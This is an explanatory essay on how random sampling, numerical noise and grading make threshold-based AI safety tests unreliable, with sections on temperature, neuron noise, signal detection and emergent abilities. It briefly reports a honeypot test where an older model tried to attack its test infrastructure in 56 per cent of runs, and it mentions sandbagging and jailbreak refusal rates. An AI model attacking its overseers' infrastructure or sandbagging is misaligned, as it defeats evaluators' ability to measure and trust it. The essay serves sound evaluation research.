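# Randomness in AI models and the reliability of threshold-based safety tests

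## Threshold tests and models that answer differently each time

In a threshold test of an AI model, testers compare the result with a fixed line and report whether it crossed that line. AI developers use such tests to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, or an unwanted habit, such as helping people who ask for something harmful. The result can affect important decisions, including when a model goes on sale and who may use it. But a language model may give different responses to the same request, so an unchanged model might pass a test one day and fail it the next.

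In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) studied how models respond to harmful requests. In one test, Larsen asked a small language model for a passage of copyrighted text twenty times, keeping the wording the same and varying only the random seed and the temperature, two settings of the software that runs the model. The model refused ten times, gave limited information with caveats seven times, and complied three times. A tester who ran the request once and got a refusal would have recorded a pass, but could easily have recorded a failure on a second run.

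That request was among the least stable in the study. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to each of four openly available models, twenty times per request. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests drew more than one kind of response. The four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the figures may not carry over to the much larger models that the leading companies test for catastrophic risks, although those models generate text in broadly the same way.

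### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these draws.

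Temperature is a setting that controls how random each draw is. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is the temperature. Suppose the first token of a reply can only be "Sorry", with a score of 2, or "Sure", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "Sorry" about 73 per cent of the time and "Sure" about 27 per cent. At 0.3 the split is roughly 97 to 3, and at 2 it is 62 to 38. At zero the formula no longer applies, and the software always takes the token with the highest score.

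An early draw can greatly affect the rest of a reply, because the model builds everything after it on the text so far. A reply that opens with "Sure" is much more likely to go on to comply. Larsen also varied the random seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator, so that each new seed gives a new series of draws. For one of Larsen's models, Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1 per cent of requests got mixed responses over five seeds at temperature zero, compared with 23.6 per cent at temperature 1. The model makes no random draws at temperature zero. Larsen attributes the mixed responses there to numerical noise, which is small differences caused by finite-precision arithmetic, and to inconsistent marking of the replies.

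### Items, trials and graders

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the developer of the Claude models, supplies most of the vocabulary for describing a test. An item is one prompt or task with a set criterion for success (Anthropic calls this a "task"). A trial is one run of the model on one item. The grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides which outcome a trial produced. In Larsen's case, the item was the request for the passage, there were twenty trials, and the grader was a second language model that sorted each reply into "refuse", "partial" or "comply".

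Many test items involve more than a single question and answer. Anthropic describes one in which the model has to fix a login system that accepts empty passwords, and the grader includes a program that checks whether the system now rejects them. The model may take many steps on such an item, with its output randomly sampled at each step, and an early mistake can spoil what follows. The grader also has to check the actual result. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking model, which may end with a message that the flight is booked, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

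Each item has its own per-attempt rate, the probability that a single trial gives the outcome the testers are counting. Anthropic cites 90 per cent on one item and 50 per cent on another as an example of the spread to expect. This spread is called between-item variation, while within-item variation is the scatter of successes and failures when a model repeats the same item. Testers have to estimate the per-attempt rate from trials, and a single trial shows only a success or a failure.

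Graders also add some disagreement. Larsen had two different models grade the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B. Over the twenty trials, 32 per cent of requests had mixed labels with one grader and 27.3 per cent with the other.

### What a model can do and what it does

Capability tests check whether a model can do a task at all, given every help, while behaviour tests measure what it does in a given situation and how often. OpenAI ran both on GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in September 2026, and described the results in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on its safeguards.

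ExploitBench tested capability by asking a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent. Because the flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. A "honeypot" test examined behaviour. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and left them an opening to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the exercise. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran this test without its production safeguards, so the figures don't describe how the models behave in ordinary use.

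Refusals affect behaviour tests and capability tests differently. A behaviour test may measure the refusals themselves. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. In a capability test, refusals can hide what a model can do, because a model that declines to write an attack scores zero even if it could have written one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, therefore calls for capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. Bringing out what a model can do is called elicitation. OpenAI still treats these test results as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method.

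Chance also affects capability tests and behaviour tests differently. In a capability test, one genuine success shows that a model can do the task at least sometimes, however often it fails. Not every correct answer is a genuine success, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing, as Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. In a behaviour test, a single refusal is very weak evidence of how often the model refuses, which is usually what people want to know.

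Some behavior falls on both sides of this division. OpenAI also studies sandbagging, where a model performs markedly differently in a test than under real conditions, and defines it as both an "ability and propensity". A tester would want to know whether the model can sandbag and whether it does.

### Where testers draw the line

Testers can draw a line on a single trial, on a score or rate, or on a capability that they describe in words.

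A threshold applied to a single trial sorts each reply into pass or fail, but some replies fall in between. Larsen recorded these separately as "partial". A tester who needed a yes or no would have had to count the seven partial replies to the copyright request as either failures or passes. The model would have failed 10 of 20 trials if they were failures, and 3 if they were passes. Capability tests have the same problem. Gekker and colleagues note that a model that gets 90 per cent of a procedure right but makes a mistake at the last step often scores zero.

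Some thresholds apply to a score or rate calculated from many trials, such as success on 50 per cent of tasks or finding a certain number of flaws from a list. Gekker and colleagues give an example in which a decision-maker worries that software developers inside a power company or similar organisation could use an AI system to attack their employer. The system reaches the threshold if its code spreads through the network and does damage 10 per cent of the time. Because the threshold is itself a probability, a model that fails nine times in ten still counts as dangerous. Testers must work out from a limited number of trials whether the true rate is above or below 10 per cent.

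A threshold described in words can be as loose as "high-school level" skill at finding flaws, another example from Gekker and colleagues. Somebody therefore has to judge what a test score indicates. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached the capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the results together with other evidence, such as how sound the test methods were. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. Senior management can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

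A single verdict can therefore involve all three kinds of threshold. A grader passes or fails each trial, the testers compare the total with a number, and a committee decides whether the total and the other evidence meet a policy's written description. Gekker and colleagues want experts to be able to agree on whether a result exceeds the threshold, and they want any debate about the threshold to happen during test design. Both are harder to achieve when the threshold is described in words than when it is a number.

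### A line in words: OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working "zero-day" exploits of every severity level for them without human help. Zero-day exploits are attacks that use flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The framework does not define words like "many" and "hardened" with numbers.

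A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In the 2025 text, the company committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first applied this in the summer of 2026. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached that level. Besides the benchmark scores, the evidence included tests led by human experts. In those tests, OpenAI reports, Astra built one attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a web page, and another that gained full control of a machine running a hardened operating system, starting from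 an ordinary user account.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It released the model on 3 September after judging the safeguards sufficient, but planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In November it gave the same rating to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and limited access to vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). By then a model also had to pass a safety review before staff could use it and another before public release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The wording of the thresholds may change, because OpenAI was revising the framework in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

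### The argument from randomness

Testers see a score, while the line concerns what the model is really like. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, insist on this gap: a test score is the starting point for an inference about capability and not a direct measurement of it. The simplest way to write the gap down comes from the testing of people, where classical test theory treats an observed score φ as the sum of a true score θ and a random error ε:

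φ = θ + ε

The error averages out to zero over many repeats, but it can push any single score up or down. If the true value is above the threshold but the verdict is "not crossed", the result is a false clearance. The reverse is a false alarm. Gekker and colleagues say that a false clearance can lead to risky decisions, while a false alarm can lead to needless limits on a model and a loss of trust in the tests.

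Larsen argues from the refusal results that one trial per request can give a false sense of security or penalise a model unfairly, depending on the seed. Stated for threshold tests in general, the argument has four premises:

1. The model's responses are partly random.
2. A repeat of the test could therefore end differently.
3. The reported verdict hides this.
4. The effect is large enough to change decisions.

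If all four hold, people who act on the verdicts are sometimes acting on luck without knowing it.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Larsen's twenty replies are relevant to the first, which concerns single trials. The second concerns the verdict of a whole test, which may combine thousands of trials, so the randomness must still affect the combined result. The third is about what developers publish. Jo and Wilson say that most evaluations do not try to quantify the full range of uncertainty, but a developer could report the number of trials and a margin of error with the verdict. The fourth depends on how close the model is to the threshold and how much weight decision-makers give the score. A refusal test with one trial per request and a committee's finding about a model like Astra differ on nearly all of these points, so the argument could succeed against only one of them.

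## How noise turns a sharp threshold into a graded probability

A model that refuses a request ten times out of twenty could still have a fixed, sharp rule for refusing. Suppose it refuses whenever some internal quantity crosses a fixed threshold. If there is random noise in that quantity, the model will refuse on some trials and not on others. How often it refuses depends on how far the quantity would be from the threshold without noise and on how large the noise is.

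### Deriving the response curve

Suppose a unit, such as a nerve cell or an alarm, responds whenever its input exceeds a threshold θ. With θ = 10 and no noise, an input of 9 never produces a response and an input of 11 always does.

Now let every trial add a random amount ε to the input x. Suppose ε follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, which measures the spread of the noise. The unit responds when x + ε > θ, which means that ε has to be larger than θ − x. The probability of that is

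P(response) = Φ((x − θ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, use the same formula for the chance that a nerve cell fires.

For an input of 9 and a noise spread of 0.5, the number inside the brackets is −2, and about 2 per cent of the bell curve lies to the left of −2. Other cases work the same way:

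| Noise spread σ | Input 9 | Input 10 | Input 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Noise makes responses more common below the threshold and less common above it. Suppose the threshold is 10. At an input of 9, the unit is silent without noise, so a downward push changes nothing, but an upward push of more than 1 produces a response. At 11, the unit would respond without noise, so only downward pushes can change the outcome. In both cases, more noise moves the probability of a response towards one half but, in this simple model, never past it.

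These probabilities form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the input. The probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of about 2.6σ, or from roughly 8.7 to 11.3 when σ is 1. Rusakov and colleagues point out that this flatter curve lets a nerve cell give different responses across a wider range of inputs, which moving the threshold could not achieve.

In this formula, the response rate depends only on the ratio (x − θ)/σ, so a tester can't tell from the rate alone whether a system is close to its threshold or further away but noisier. With a threshold of 10, for example, an input of 9 with a spread of 1 gives a response on 16 per cent of trials, and so does an input of 8 with a spread of 2. A graded curve also doesn't prove that there is noise, since a mix of easy and hard items can produce one too.

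### Smoothing in nerve cells

Neuroscientists have studied this mechanism closely because nerve cells have a threshold and a lot of noise. A cell spikes, or sends a brief electrical pulse, when the voltage across its membrane gets high enough. It receives signals from other cells through synapses, which are unreliable. According to Rusakov and colleagues, a signal arriving at a typical synapse in the brain causes a chemical release 20 to 80 per cent of the time. If ten signals reach a cell at about the same moment, anywhere from none to all of them may get through.

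Many nerve cells send a stream of spikes whose rate grows with the input, rather than a simple yes or no. In a simple model, the output is zero when the input x is below the threshold θ and x − θ when it is above, so the graph has a sharp corner at θ. Noise rounds off that corner. With θ = 10 and a noise spread of 1, the average output at an input of 9 is 0.08 instead of 0, because noise sometimes pushes the input above the threshold, and the output can't go negative when noise pushes the input down. The average is 0.40 instead of 0 at an input of 10, and 1.08 instead of 1 at 11. At 12 it is 2.01, almost the same as the 2 it would be without noise.

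Keil (2015), in *Dendritic Pooling of Noisy Threshold Processes Can Explain Many Properties*, describes the resulting curve as close to a power law near the threshold and a straight line far from it. In a power law, the output is proportional to the input raised to a fixed power. Persi, Hansel and colleagues (2011), in *Power-Law Input-Output Transfer Functions Explain the Contrast-Response and Tuning Properties of Neurons*, found the same smoothing in a more detailed simulation of cells in the visual cortex. Without noise, the simulated cells began to fire at a definite current. When the team added enough noise to make the membrane voltage vary by 3 to 4 millivolts, about as much as in living animals, the firing rate rose in a smooth upward curve. For one class of cells, a power law with an exponent of 2.35 fitted this curve well. The exponent depends on the range of currents in the fit,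 so it isn't a fixed property of the cell.

Averaging over repeated trials smooths a threshold, and so does averaging over many units at once. Keil proposes that a single cell can average over many units. His example is a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. It pools many noisy inputs, each with its own threshold, and the combined response is a curve with no visible threshold. The simulations used 500 inputs, but about ten gave nearly the same predictions.

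### Weak signals that noise makes detectable

Noise raises the response rate below the threshold, so it can let a system detect inputs that would otherwise have no effect. This is called stochastic resonance. Onorato, D'Alessandro and colleagues demonstrated it in mouse cells in *Noise Enhances Action Potential Generation in Mouse Sensory Neurons via Stochastic Resonance* (2016).

The team grew sensory neurons in dishes and injected current into them through a fine glass pipette. For each neuron, they found the largest pulse that rarely or never made the cell spike. They then delivered one pulse a second, alternating between five plain pulses and five with random noise added. Across six neurons, plain pulses set off spikes in 27 of 200 trials (about 14 per cent), and pulses with noise did so in 147 of 185 (79 per cent). Noise alone set off none. The effect varied considerably between cells.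 Adding noise raised the response from 5 spikes in 35 trials to 40 in 40 in one cell, and from none in 20 to 8 in 15 in another.

The noise in that experiment also ran between the pulses, so it might have changed the state of the cells before a pulse arrived. Onorato and colleagues therefore tested another 38 neurons with noise during the pulses only. Spikes followed 447 of 1,748 plain pulses and 1,003 of 1,670 noisy ones, and the increase was statistically significant in 33 of the 38 cells.

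A rate of 79 per cent doesn't fit the simple formula, under which noise can't raise the response rate to a weak input above one half. But the formula assumes one draw of noise per trial, and the equipment changed the noise every 0.02 milliseconds during pulses of 30 or 40 milliseconds. The membrane smooths out most of these rapid changes, but a cell still gets several chances to cross its threshold in one pulse. Nine independent chances of 16 per cent each would produce a spike 79 per cent of the time. Onorato and colleagues also suggest that rapid changes in voltage are better at opening the channels that start a spike. The threshold didn't move, since spikes began at about the same voltage with and without noise, but the cells reached it about a millisecond sooner with noise.

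Too much noise removes the benefit. In all six of the original neurons, the match between pulses and spikes was best at a moderate level of noise and got worse beyond it. The threshold formula shows why. Suppose the threshold is 10, the background input is 5, and a weak signal raises it to 9. With a noise spread of 0.5, the unit responds to the signal 2 per cent of the time and almost never to the background. With a spread of 2, it responds to the signal 31 per cent of the time and to the background less than 1 per cent. With a spread of 20, it responds to the signal 48 per cent of the time and to the background 40 per cent, so an observer can infer very little from a response about whether there was a signal.

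Even moderate noise is usually second best to a well-placed threshold. Rusakov and colleagues simulated a brain cell with 50 synapses and input slightly too weak to make it spike reliably. Varying the strength of the synapses by 5 per cent made the spikes fairly reliable, but lowering the cell's threshold by making it more excitable worked better. They conclude that a cell that could always keep its threshold at the best level would do best without noise. Real brains keep adjusting their connections as they learn, so the threshold is often a little off, and noise then ensures that some signals get through.

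### The same mechanism in a language model

A language model picks each token by an exact version of this process. The software could get the same result without calculating any probabilities, by adding a random number to each score and taking the token with the highest total.

The random numbers have to come from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values such as the highest flood of the year. For each token, the software draws a random number U between 0 and 1, computes G = −ln(−ln U), and adds TG to the token's score z, where T is the temperature. It then picks the token with the largest z + TG.

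To see why this works, divide every total by T, which doesn't change which one is largest, and write a for z/T. A Gumbel number falls below g with probability exp(−e^(−g)). The chance that token i has a total close to m, and that all the other tokens have lower totals, is therefore proportional to

e^(a_i − m) × exp(−S e^(−m))

where S is the sum of e^(a) over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Adding up this chance over every possible value of m (an integral, in calculus) gives

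P(token i wins) = e^(a_i)/S

This is the temperature formula, in which each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T).

With only two tokens, the choice depends on the gap Δ between their scores. The higher-scoring token wins unless the noise closes the gap, so the threshold is at a gap of zero. The difference between two Gumbel numbers follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like the bell curve, and the probability that the higher-scoring token wins is

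P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T))

Here σ, the standard deviation of the noise on the gap, is about 1.8 times the temperature T. In the earlier example, the gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" was 1. With that gap, the model picks "Sorry" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 99.995 per cent at 0.1, where the chance of "Sure" is about one in 22,000. As the temperature approaches zero, the curve becomes a sharp step again, although small numerical differences between runs can remain.

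The formula is exact for a single token but only a rough guide to whether a whole reply is a refusal. A refusal can begin in many ways, and their probabilities add up. Suppose a model has two refusing first words, "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", each with a score of 1, and one compliant first word, "Sure", with a score of 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the two refusing words have a combined probability of 55 per cent. This falls to 42 per cent at 0.5 and about 1 per cent at 0.1. The model goes from refusing slightly more often than it complies to almost always complying, because "Sure" has the highest score of any single word. This can't happen with only two tokens, because the higher-scoring one is more likely at every temperature.

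A model can also switch between complying and refusing partway through a reply. It may start by complying and then break off, or open with an apology and give the information anyway. If a compliant reply had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning into a refusal at each token, 26 per cent of 300-token replies would do so. No single score gap describes all of these possible turning points, and the grader then has to sort the finished text into a category. A smooth curve of refusals against temperature or request severity is therefore not good evidence that a model has a single internal threshold for refusing.

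### Do the senses have a threshold?

Psychologists faced the same problem with people, whose thresholds they also couldn't observe directly. If someone notices a faint tone on half the trials, a fixed threshold plus noise is only one possible explanation. In the 1960s researchers argued over whether the senses have a threshold at all.

The older view was high-threshold theory. Schmidt (2015) explains in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* that, under this theory, a strong enough stimulus puts the observer in a "detect" state, in which they report it without error. Otherwise they can only guess. False alarms, where the observer reports a stimulus that wasn't there, must then all be guesses, and experimenters can correct for them. If H is the hit rate (the share of real stimuli that the observer reports) and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of stimuli truly detected is (H − F)/(1 −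 F).

Signal detection theory replaced the fixed sensory threshold with a decision. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who wonders whether a person is approaching. The sounds and shapes provide evidence whose strength varies randomly but tends to be higher when somebody is there. The observer says "yes" if the evidence exceeds a criterion, and can move that criterion. An observer who expects a friend lowers it. So does one who screens luggage for bombs, because a miss is far worse than a false alarm, although the rarity of bombs is a reason to raise it.

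The theory separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise from how willing they are to say "yes". Experimenters measure the first with d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. They calculate it as z(H) − z(F), where z is the inverse of Φ. In one of Landy's examples, an observer reports 47 of 60 signals and gives 21 false alarms in 60 trials without a signal. H is therefore 78 per cent and F is 35 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 1.17.

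The two theories predict different hit rates if this observer becomes more cautious and lowers the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent. Under high-threshold theory, the observer truly detects 67 per cent of the signals and only guesses less often, so the hit rate should fall to 68 per cent. Under signal detection theory, a stricter criterion also rejects many real signals, so the hit rate should fall to about 32 per cent. A graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, known as an ROC curve, should be a straight line under high-threshold theory and a bowed curve under signal detection theory.

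The psychologist John Swets argued against the high threshold in *Is There a Sensory Threshold?* (1961). A National Academies text cites him among the researchers whose tests led the field to reject the high-threshold model. In one kind of test, a signal appeared in one of four time intervals, and observers who picked the wrong interval could try again. Under high-threshold theory, a wrong first choice means that the observer detected nothing, so the second choice is a guess among the remaining three intervals and should be right one time in three. Swets and his colleagues found that people did better than that. Signal detection theory can explain this, because when noise makes the evidence for another interval strongest, the interval with the signal often has the second-strongest evidence.

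In *A Threshold Theory for Simple Detection Experiments* (1963), R. Duncan Luce defended a different kind of threshold, one low enough for noise alone to cross it sometimes, so false alarms need not be guesses. Observers still have only two internal states, but their answers may not match them. To avoid false alarms, they sometimes say "no" in the detect state, and to avoid misses, they sometimes say "yes" in the non-detect state. Landy shows that the ROC curve for a model of this type consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner.

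Luce's theory could explain why hits and false alarms rise and fall together without giving up the threshold. It was also hard to refute with a few data points, because it doesn't fix where the corner lies. For the cautious observer above, a low threshold could fit any hit rate from 11 to 68 per cent, including the 32 per cent that signal detection theory predicts. A continuous scale of evidence easily explains degrees of confidence, but the two-state account has more trouble with them, since every trial that ends in the same state gives the observer the same evidence.

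The second-choice results didn't rule out every threshold either. Swets and his colleagues said their own hybrid theory, which combined noise with a low threshold, could fit the data. *Contrast discrimination*, a later paper that discusses second responses, confirms that their hybrid fits, though slightly less well than two rival models.

Signal detection theory has a clear advantage over high-threshold theory for practical measurement. In *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, LaMagna, Umino and Solessio (2024) trained seven mice to poke their noses into one hole after a dim flash and into another when there was none. They used both theories to estimate the faintest light each mouse could see. The high-threshold estimates, corrected for guessing, varied 13-fold between mice and closely followed each animal's tendency to answer "flash". The signal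 detection estimates varied sixfold and didn't depend on that tendency.

The same confusion can affect a refusal test. A model that refuses more harmful requests may be better at recognising them, or it may refuse more of everything. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. To tell which explanation applies, a tester would also need to know how often each model refuses harmless requests, which is its false-alarm rate in Landy's sense.

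### When the scoring rule creates the jump

A strict scoring rule can have the opposite effect to noise and make a gradual improvement look like a sharp threshold. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the per-step chance multiplied by itself 50 times:

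| Success per step | Average steps right, out of 50 | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 49 | 36% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |

If a model's success rate on each step of a long task rose from 90 to 99 per cent, a grader who gave credit for each step would see only that rise, while one who counted only completed tasks would see the model go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Nothing inside the model would have crossed a threshold. A mistake on a real task is often less damaging, because the model may notice and fix it.

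Changing the sampling temperature can produce the same jump without any change to the model. Suppose each step is a choice between a right and a wrong token, and the right one scores 2.2 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and completes 0.5 per cent of the tasks. At a temperature of 0.5, it gets each step right almost 99 per cent of the time and completes 54 per cent.

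This effect was central to a debate about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that could not be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these sudden improvements came from the choice of score. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models seemed to improve suddenly when only a fully correct answer counted, but much more smoothly when the score measured how far each answer was from the correct one. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-processing models by choosing a strict score.

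Later work supported part of this argument. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu and colleagues sampled small models a very large number of times and found steady improvement at success rates that an ordinary test would have recorded as zero. On some tasks, though, performance still improved faster than a standard trend would predict. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, even with continuous scores. The scoring rule therefore explains some sudden jumps but probably not all of them.

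A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still matter in practice. An attack that needs 50 correct steps does no harm if the last one fails, so the share of completed attacks may be what a safety test should measure. But that share gives little warning of a coming jump. A developer who tracked only completed attacks would see 0.5 per cent for one model and perhaps 61 per cent for the next. Tracking individual steps would have revealed that the first model already got nine out of ten right.

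## Where the randomness in a language model comes from

A model may refuse a request on Monday and comply on Tuesday for several reasons. It may have sampled different tokens, or a busy server may have rounded numbers differently. In a longer task, a website may have failed to load. The grader may have given different verdicts on nearly identical replies. If the developer trained the model again between the two tests, a new random seed will have produced a slightly different model. These sources of randomness differ greatly in size, and removing one does not remove the others.

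### Random draws of tokens

For a single reply, the random draw of each token is usually the largest source of randomness, and it is the only one that developers add on purpose. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 more than quadrupled the share of requests with mixed responses, and the other three models showed similar patterns. Most requests still got the same kind of response every time, so an index of average consistency across the four models fell only from 0.977 to 0.942. The models complied least often at a temperature of 1, in 3.0 per cent of cases, possibly because more of the text was incoherent.

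The draws only look random. The software calculates each one from the seed and the token's position in the text (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). The same seed and the same probabilities should therefore give the same reply. In practice, the same seed often gives different replies because the probabilities change slightly from run to run.

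Most software can also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. With a setting called top-p, it selects tokens from the most likely down until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, then draws only from those. Suppose the first token of a reply has a 97 per cent chance of being "Sorry" and a 3 per cent chance of being "Sure". A top-p of 0.95 leaves only "Sorry", so a tester could repeat the request a thousand times and never see a reply that opens with "Sure". A user whose software keeps every token would see one about three times in a hundred.

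### Why rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The computer may have to round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

Computers can round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a program that shuffled and added eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the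 true answer of zero.

Language models do an enormous number of such additions, often in a format called BF16 that has only about two or three decimal digits of precision. But rounding alone can't explain why the results change, because a computer that always added in the same order would always make the same errors. On a graphics processor (GPU), the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result every time, even over 1,000 repeats, and the calculations that models use to generate text rarely depend on which of the GPU's many cores finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of a common explanation, that the results change because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause.

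What changes is the size of the batch. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software picks the fastest way to share out the work:

1. With many requests, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do whole sums by itself.
2. With only a few requests, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and then adds their subtotals.
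3. The split changes the order of addition. In the example above, one core working from left to right gets 1,000. If one core takes the 1,000 and another takes the two 4s, the subtotals add up to 1,010.

The number of requests depends on how many other people are using the server, so a tester who sends the same prompt at noon and at midnight can get slightly different token scores. The server would still repeat its results exactly if it received the same set of requests.

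### How a near-tie changes a whole answer

At temperature zero, these rounding errors usually have no effect, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next. They can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two runs that produced identical text up to a certain point. In one run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75 per cent against 43.91 for "have". In the other, it was "have", with 46.65 per cent against 46.64 for "know". After that, the model was continuing two different texts, so later differences between the runs could be far larger than a rounding error.

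Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens with a large model, Qwen3-235B. It asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies had the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

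The company then rewrote the parts of the software that do the additions, so that the order no longer depends on the batch. For one long calculation, the usual software cuts the numbers into equal parts, and the number of parts depends on how busy the cores are. The new version always cuts them into parts of a fixed size, such as 256 numbers, with a smaller part at the end if necessary. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. A better attention routine reduced this to 42 seconds.

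Many of the differences between those 80 replies wouldn't change a grader's verdict. For example, both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, because Queens is in New York City. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups to see how much numerical noise changes test scores (published at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). The set-ups combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests. FP32 is a more precise format with about seven decimal digits.

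| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

A spread of 9.15 points is very large, about the same as the 9.1 points that would come from tossing a coin to decide whether each of the 30 AIME'24 answers was right. The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, up to 32,768 tokens in this experiment, so near-ties have many chances to occur. The other two models had a limit of 2,048 tokens.

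On MATH500, which has 500 problems, gains and losses on individual problems mostly cancel out. In BF16, more than 90 per cent of the first model's answers diverged at some point between set-ups, yet its score had a spread of only about one point. In FP32, 2.2 per cent of the answers diverged. These spreads include changes of hardware as well as batch size, so someone who always uses the same machines might see smaller ones. The models were also small, and Yuan and colleagues note that those with more than 70 billion parameters might behave differently.

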